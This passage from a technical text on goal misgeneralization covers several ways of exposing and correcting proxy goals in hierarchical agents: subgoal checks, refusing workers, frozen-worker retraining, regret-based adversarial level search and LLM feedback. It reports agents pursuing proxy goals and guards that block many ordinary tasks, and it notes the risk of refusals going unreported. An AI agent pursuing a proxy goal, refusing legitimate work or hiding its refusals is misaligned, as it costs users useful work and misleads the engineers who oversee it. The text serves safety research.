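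Training can also make commands more literal, so that the controller names the place it is trying to get the worker to reach. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the controller credit for a command only if the worker gets within a set distance of the subgoal. If the worker misses, the method records zero reward and marks the attempt as over, so the controller gains nothing from what happens next. A separate record gives credit for the last waypoint the worker reached. A controller trained this way has little reason to name one place to get the worker to another.

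Hwang and colleagues wanted to make long tasks easier to learn, and readable commands are a side effect. Their trained controller also needs fewer commands. In simple tasks, it often commands the final goal immediately, and the worker follows waypoints to reach it.

Commanding the final destination directly could expose a proxy earlier. In the altered maze, where the target is at the first corner, a HIRO controller that has learned to go to the far end gives the same commands as a good controller until the robot reaches the corner. A controller that commanded its final destination would give (0, 16) at the start, and a check could compare this with the target before the robot moved. But someone would have to specify the intended destination, and a long command leaves fewer natural points at which to intervene if the check misses the error.

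### Workers that can refuse

A worker that carries out every command depends entirely on the controller and any outside checks. A worker that can refuse adds another chance to stop a wrong goal, but it will also refuse some right ones. Suppose it refuses a share $r$ of wrong goals and a share $f$ of right ones. In the household example, the value of an attempt becomes

$$V = p\,\big[10\,(1-w)(1-f) - 40\,w\,(1-r)\big],$$

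where $w$ is again the share of wrong goals and $p$ the worker's success rate. The option to refuse helps if $40\,w\,r$ is greater than $10\,(1-w)\,f$.

The guards in the RoboSafe experiments suggest realistic error rates. Compared with unguarded agents, RoboSafe prevented about 94% of the hazardous executions, but also 7.5% of the ordinary successes. A worker that refused at these rates would be better than an obedient one if more than about 2% of commands were wrong. ThinkSafe prevented 91% of the hazardous executions and 75% of the ordinary successes, so its break-even point is about 17%. When 10% of goals are wrong and the worker is the strong one, the value is 4.75 without refusal, 7.7 at RoboSafe's rates and 1.8 at ThinkSafe's.

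These figures are optimistic for proxy goals, which are harder to recognize than a fork in a microwave. If the worker can't tell wrong goals from right ones, $r$ equals $f$, and when 10% of goals are wrong, refusal only reduces useful work. The calculation also assumes that a refused task is lost. If the worker reports its refusal and a person answers quickly, a mistaken refusal does much less harm.

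A worker built on a language model can't be relied on to refuse when it should. Without a guard, the GPT-4o agents in *RoboSafe* refused only 2.3% of the hazardous instructions for the right reason. A model that receives single subtasks from another model has even less information. With a camera it might detect the fork, but it can't compare the subtask with the user's request.

Giving the worker the user's original request would help it check commanded goals, but would lose some of the simplicity of hiding information from the worker. Training the worker to refuse also requires a reward that depends on whether the goal is good, which strict reward hiding rules out. A worker trained this way may also learn the controller's proxy, as a worker trained on mixed rewards may. After engineers correct the controller, it might then refuse the new, correct commands because they look unusual.

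A separate guard is easier to replace when this happens. Wherever the check is done, the agent should log a refusal as a refusal. If a worker does something else without reporting the refusal, the log shows a missed goal, and an engineer may spend time training a skill the worker already has.

### Retraining the controller and keeping the worker

Checking goals doesn't change which goals the controller tends to choose. To correct that, engineers can freeze the worker and retrain only the controller, so the maze robot doesn't have to learn to walk again. Old records also stay accurate because the same command keeps producing the same behaviour, which makes HIRO's correction for a changing worker unnecessary. If the target moves, engineers can recompute the rewards in old records, though the records cover only places the robot visited.

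HIRO's experiments give mixed evidence about training a controller on top of a frozen worker. When Nachum and colleagues froze a worker trained on random goals, the agent did worse than the full version of HIRO at navigation, as described earlier, but better at collecting apples. No other variant beat the full version on any task. Freezing the worker probably does the least harm when the corrected controller needs much the same movements as the old one.

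A worker that learned alongside a faulty controller has had more practice at the wrong goals, which can prevent retraining from fixing the controller even if the reward is correct. Suppose reaching the right goal earns a reward of 10, but the worker succeeds only 15% of the time. Using the wrong bin earns 2, and the worker succeeds 95% of the time. The expected rewards are 1.5 and 1.9, so a controller that maximizes reward will learn to choose the wrong bin. Before retraining the controller, engineers should therefore measure how often the worker reaches the corrected goals and train it further on those it often misses.

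The controller may also retain the old goal, as Brown and Young found when they trained agents in two stages. Retraining the controller from random weights avoids this but takes longer. An evaluator or cost model may need more training too, since the new controller will propose goals that the old one never did.

None of this helps if the new training repeats the old situations, because a controller that has learned the proxy already earns full reward in them. The engineers need situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different commands, but they may not know what the proxy is.

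### Searching for situations that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that searches for such situations automatically. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Their method uses an adversary, a procedure that picks levels where the agent has high regret. The agent then trains on those levels. In symbols, the aim is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi, \theta),$$

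where $G(\pi, \theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$.

If the target is away from the far end in only 1 of 1,000 levels, a controller that has learned the proxy has an average regret of at most 0.001, and ordinary training may never correct the error. But the adversary can choose the unusual level every time, which can raise the average regret to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on this objective has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the levels. This is because, if the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on all of them, so a nearly optimal one can't have a large regret on any. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

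The adversary uses regret because a low return can just mean that a level is hard. An adversary that sought the lowest return could keep choosing levels where even a perfect agent earns almost nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a proxy goal can persist under this kind of training.

Actual training approximates the ideal adversary with a store of difficult levels:

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary mix, run the current agent on them, and estimate its regret on each.
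2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their estimates.
4. Make small random changes to these levels, and keep the changed versions if the agent's estimated regret on them is high.

The full procedure is called ACCEL. A simpler method, *prioritized level replay*, uses only the first three steps. Neither needs a description of the proxy.

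The experiments used the three games described earlier. In the game where the cheese is usually in a corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be ones that separate the two goals, while every regret-based method worked with 1%, and some with less. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving each level. It largely kept the agent from pursuing the proxy goal in all three games, at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

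When no such levels existed, prioritized replay couldn't find any. ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes could create them, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner, but in the main experiments the changes couldn't do this. It therefore matters which changes engineers permit, and they have to choose without knowing the proxy. In the maze, they could let the procedure move the target, the starting point and the walls.

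### Where the search fails

Exact regret values are rarely available outside small games. The practical alternative estimates regret as the agent's best score on a level minus its current average there. This estimate failed in the game of keys and chests. Levels that separate the goals have many keys and few chests, so an agent that pursues keys seldom gets a high score by luck. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it could open two more.

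In that game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training, probably because it used misleading estimates to change levels. Prioritized replay, which can't change levels, was affected less.

The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels, where rewards are often least reliable because designers rarely think about such cases. And engineers must be able to train the agent in the situations the adversary picks, which is much easier in a simulator than in a home.

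These experiments trained single policies, so the definition of regret needs to change when the worker is frozen. Suppose one maze has a step that the worker can't climb. If regret is measured against a perfect agent, the controller's regret there is 1 whatever it commands, so the adversary would keep choosing that maze instead of one where the controller could improve. Engineers should instead compare the controller with the best result any controller could get from this worker. They can estimate that result by running the worker with perfect goals, as in an oracle test.

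In an earlier attempt at repair, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to supply the missing feedback when engineers can't change the training levels or have no reward for new ones. They trained an agent in mazes with the cheese in a region around the upper right corner, and paused training two thirds of the way through. GPT-4 Turbo then analysed samples of the agent's behaviour, and in 80% of queries it identified that the agent might be confusing the cheese with its location.

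They next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had the model compare pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on 1,800 pairs and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. The agent then found the cheese in new places more often than before for seven sizes of the region, and about as often for three others.

GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a path reached the cheese. A supervisor may therefore be able to correct a controller without being able to do its job. But the method didn't help when the region where the cheese could appear was smallest. The cheese was then always in the corner during training, so the new reward could not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Better feedback helps only if the agent also meets situations where the two goals receive different feedback.

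Engineers can't use the situations from the repair as the final test, because the controller has now trained on them and may have learned a new proxy that fits them all. For example, if every moved target was still in the middle of the corridor, the controller might have learned to find targets only there. The test should put targets in places that neither the original training nor the repair included. If the worker is frozen, these should also be places it is known to reach.
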